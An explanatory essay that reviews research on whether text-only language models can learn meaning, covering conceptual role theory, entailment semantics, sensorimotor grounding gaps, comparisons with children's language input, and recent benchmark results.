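In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. People understand "justice", which has no visible referent, and "aphid-sized accordion", which refers to nothing that exists. They would also recognise a postage stamp made of glass, or one that existed only online, even if they had never imagined such a thing. Something is a stamp because people pay for it to have a letter delivered.

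On this view, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" consists mainly of its relations to concepts such as payment, letters and delivery. Text contains evidence of these relations because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Whether a model has learned the relations then depends on its internal states, and knowing that it was trained on text isn't enough to settle the question.

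In one study, a text-only model reproduced much of the structure of colour, arranging colours much as people perceive them. In another, language models needed only a few examples to connect such a structure to the real one. A text-only model may therefore lack only the link between its concepts and the world.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some words and not for others. They expect experience of perceiving and acting to make a model's understanding richer, and they don't claim that models capture meaning exactly as people do. Some of their evidence is also weaker now. In 2022, they cited brain-scan studies in which the models trained on the most text matched the scans best. AlKhamissi and colleagues have since found that Pythia's match to the brain's language network stopped improving after a few billion tokens.

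Others accept that reference matters but deny that each speaker needs direct contact with what a word refers to. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that uses the name. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words of models trained on a community's writing may refer to things in much the same way. The paper also reports that in 2022, about half of language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

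### Can a model learn from text what follows from what?

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the reverse. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that if speakers follow certain rules, a model that predicts text perfectly would contain enough information to tell which sentences entail which.

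In the simplest version, speakers choose what to say at random from the things they believe. A sentence *x* then entails a sentence *y* exactly when the text "*x*, *y*" is as probable as the text "*x*, *x*".

Suppose that John is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two cats. Speakers can say "John has two cats", say "John has a cat", or stop. If John has two cats, all three options are open, so each has a probability of 1/3. If he has one, only "John has a cat" and stopping are open, and each has a probability of 1/2. The probabilities of texts that begin with two sentences are:

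| First sentence | Second sentence | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cats | A cat | 1/3 × 1/9 | 0.037 |
| Two cats | Two cats | 1/3 × 1/9 | 0.037 |
| A cat | Two cats | 1/3 × 1/9 | 0.037 |
| A cat | A cat | 1/3 × (1/4 + 1/9) | 0.120 |

The first two rows are equal, so having two cats entails having a cat, but the last two differ, so the reverse isn't true. Someone who had never seen a cat could work this out just from how often each text occurs.

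Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. The main theorem assumes that they try to be informative and brief, so they seldom say what they have already implied. In that case, *x* entails *y* exactly when

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$)

where $ marks the end of the text. Roughly, adding *y* after *x* is then as redundant as saying *y* twice.

Merrill and colleagues estimated how much text someone would need to apply this test by counting sentences. For four-word sentences, they would need about 10 billion, roughly the size of GPT-3's training corpus. For ten-word sentences, they would need about 10¹⁷, or ten million such corpora. A language model can estimate probabilities for sentences it has never seen, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that the models of the time did this well enough.

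#### The test works backwards

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using standard sets of sentence pairs that people had labelled. The models' probabilities separated entailed sentences from others well above chance, but entailed sentences were generally more likely to come next, whereas the theory predicted they would be less likely.

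People repeat themselves more than the theory predicted. In text from six sources, including Wikipedia, news and restaurant reviews, 0.2% to 1.9% of sentences followed logically from the five before them. Speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce at most a few such sentences in 100,000. Merrill and colleagues suggest that people often restate a point to explain it.

So the theorem doesn't describe real text, but real models do learn something about entailment. Better models generally scored higher on the main sets of pairs. But the researchers needed the labels to discover that they had to reverse the test, and the original direction worked better for sentences with "and" and "or".

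They also followed the Pythia model with 12 billion parameters through training. Its probabilities became steadily better at separating entailed sentences from others, with a sharp improvement at around 1 billion tokens. This separation kept improving even after Pythia's fit to human reading times began to fall. So a model can become less like human readers while it gets better at representing how sentences are related in meaning.

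This is good evidence against the premise that form carries too little information for a model to learn any aspect of meaning. But entailment connects sentences only to each other, so a model could identify every sentence that follows from "This is a coconut" and still be unable to recognise a coconut.

### What text-only models miss about the senses

In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Ellie Pavlick argues that experiments should settle the question. If grounded and ungrounded models represent concepts in the same way, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for those concepts.

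The most detailed comparison is in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which used human ratings of about 4,442 words. Some ratings were for general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others measured how strongly people experience what a word refers to through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, or through actions with five parts of the body.

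Xu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions as the human raters. They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less well than those people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence of worse agreement:

| Model | Trained on | General qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
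| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text, images and video | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Models have an advantage on this measure because their ratings can be as steady as an average over many people, so their failures are more informative than their successes. The two text-only models failed on every sense and every kind of action, as we would expect if text leaves out part of sensory and motor experience. Controlling for the words' concreteness made little difference.

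Training on images seems to help with vision. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on the dimensions that people's ratings link most closely to sight, and the strength of that link accounted for 70% of the variation in gains. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also differ in other ways, and OpenAI has published little about how it trained them.

The results for taste are hard to explain by images. GPT-3.5's agreement with people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below the agreement between people, while GPT-4's was 0.05 below. People's ratings for taste and sight are almost unrelated, and pictures don't provide any experience of taste. More text, a larger model or better post-training may have produced this gain. If so, GPT-3.5's poor score on taste did not reflect a limit of text in general. However, Gemini was still about five standard deviations below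 that benchmark, so images and a newer design don't guarantee improvement.

A model can also improve on these ratings without new sensory input. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that fine-tuning a model on part of the human ratings, which were numbers people had typed, substantially improved its performance. The model may have already contained the information, or the ratings may have supplied it.

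Models' weak performance on sensory ratings is stronger evidence against human-like meaning than against competence. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that people born with little or no sight can represent colour concepts much as sighted people do, though they may have learned about objects through touch and other senses. They speak fluently, so a person can use language competently without a sense that others rely on.

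#### Ratings improve with scale, but free answers don't

In newer models, the result depends on the kind of question. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". They sorted the answers into four categories: sensation and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and word associations. For each category, they checked whether the nouns that drew many such answers from people also drew many from the models.

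The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, while the expected correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, the corresponding figures were 0.37 and 0.92. In the first experiment, the models listed too many word associations and too few emotions. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people, and the models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

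The same models did much better when asked to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including emotion, colour and social life. The best reached 0.76, against a human limit of about 0.87, and larger models generally did better. For the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human limit on the ratings and 32% in free answers. So the models can identify that a word has to do with emotion when asked, but this has little influence on what they list when the prompt doesn't mention emotion.

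The free answers are some of the strongest evidence that models don't represent meaning as people do. Models scored far below the human limit in two experiments, and larger models did no better. But missing grounding may not be the reason. Neither different prompts nor the ability to handle images closed the gap. Pretrained models were somewhat closer to people than their post-trained versions, so post-training may have caused part of the gap. The study also varied model size, not the amount of text, so it can't show that text has reached a limit.

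### How much language does a child need?

A child hears about 100 million words by the age of 12. Llama 2's training text was about 15,000 times as long, if a token averages three quarters of a word. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text.

These figures show that language models learn much less from each word than children do. Models might still learn the same things from more text, so the figures don't show that there is anything models can't learn.

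Children also learn by seeing and handling the things people talk about, by asking questions, and by finding out whether others have understood them. They may have a better way of learning than today's networks, too. We can't tell from the difference in word counts how much each of these contributes. A fairer experiment would train the same model on a child's 100 million words, with and without a record of what the child saw and did.

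The BabyLM results suggest that children's advantage over language models is uneven, since models trained on 100 million words do well on grammar but remain close to chance on some tests of world knowledge. Children probably get much of that knowledge from living in the world, while a model trained only on text can learn it only if someone has written it down.

If models learn so inefficiently that they need more text than exists, text could be sufficient for understanding in principle but never in practice. Merrill and colleagues, for example, calculated that their counting method would need 10¹⁷ sentences. Such estimates apply only to a particular method, though, and a better one may need far less text.

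### What can the newest models tell us?

The strongest models now make few mistakes on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

Individual people got 91% of the original questions right, from which the researchers later wrote variants. The choice of questions favoured people, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model got wrong and at least three out of four people got right. The best models are therefore at least as accurate as a typical person on these tasks.

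The models are less reliable than their single-try scores suggest. Each question comes in four similar versions, and a stricter score measures the chance that a model answers every version correctly on all four tries. The five best models averaged 86% on this stricter score. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction.

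Other tests show weaknesses in vision. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models initially tested failed 16% of the 2,876 items on each of three attempts.

In about 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model accepted a false premise or missed a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question. Models made the same kind of mistake on Memo Trap and other tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, so the problem hasn't disappeared.

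These scores are strong evidence that current systems can use language competently in short written tasks. They can't show that text was enough, because the systems have had at least three other kinds of help:

- Images can teach a model about objects, colours and positions that writers seldom describe. Errors in reading a picture, in turn, reveal little about what the model has learned from text.
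- Reinforcement learning tells a model whether its answers succeed. If the reward depends on running a program the model has written, for example, the model learns from what programs actually do. The learner in Bender and Koller's Java story never gets that information.
- Extra computation lets a model work through a problem before it answers. Kelly and colleagues found that changing the reasoning setting of one Gemini 4 model from low to high raised its strict score on mathematics and rule-following from 55% to 98%, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. The model's training was the same in both cases.

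Developers change all of these between generations, often along with model size and the choice of text, so a newer model's higher score can't be credited to more text. A lasting failure on a written task would be more informative, because text alone would probably not succeed where text combined with everything else had failed. Researchers would still have to check that post-training hadn't caused the failure, as it may partly have done for the free answers about abstract nouns.
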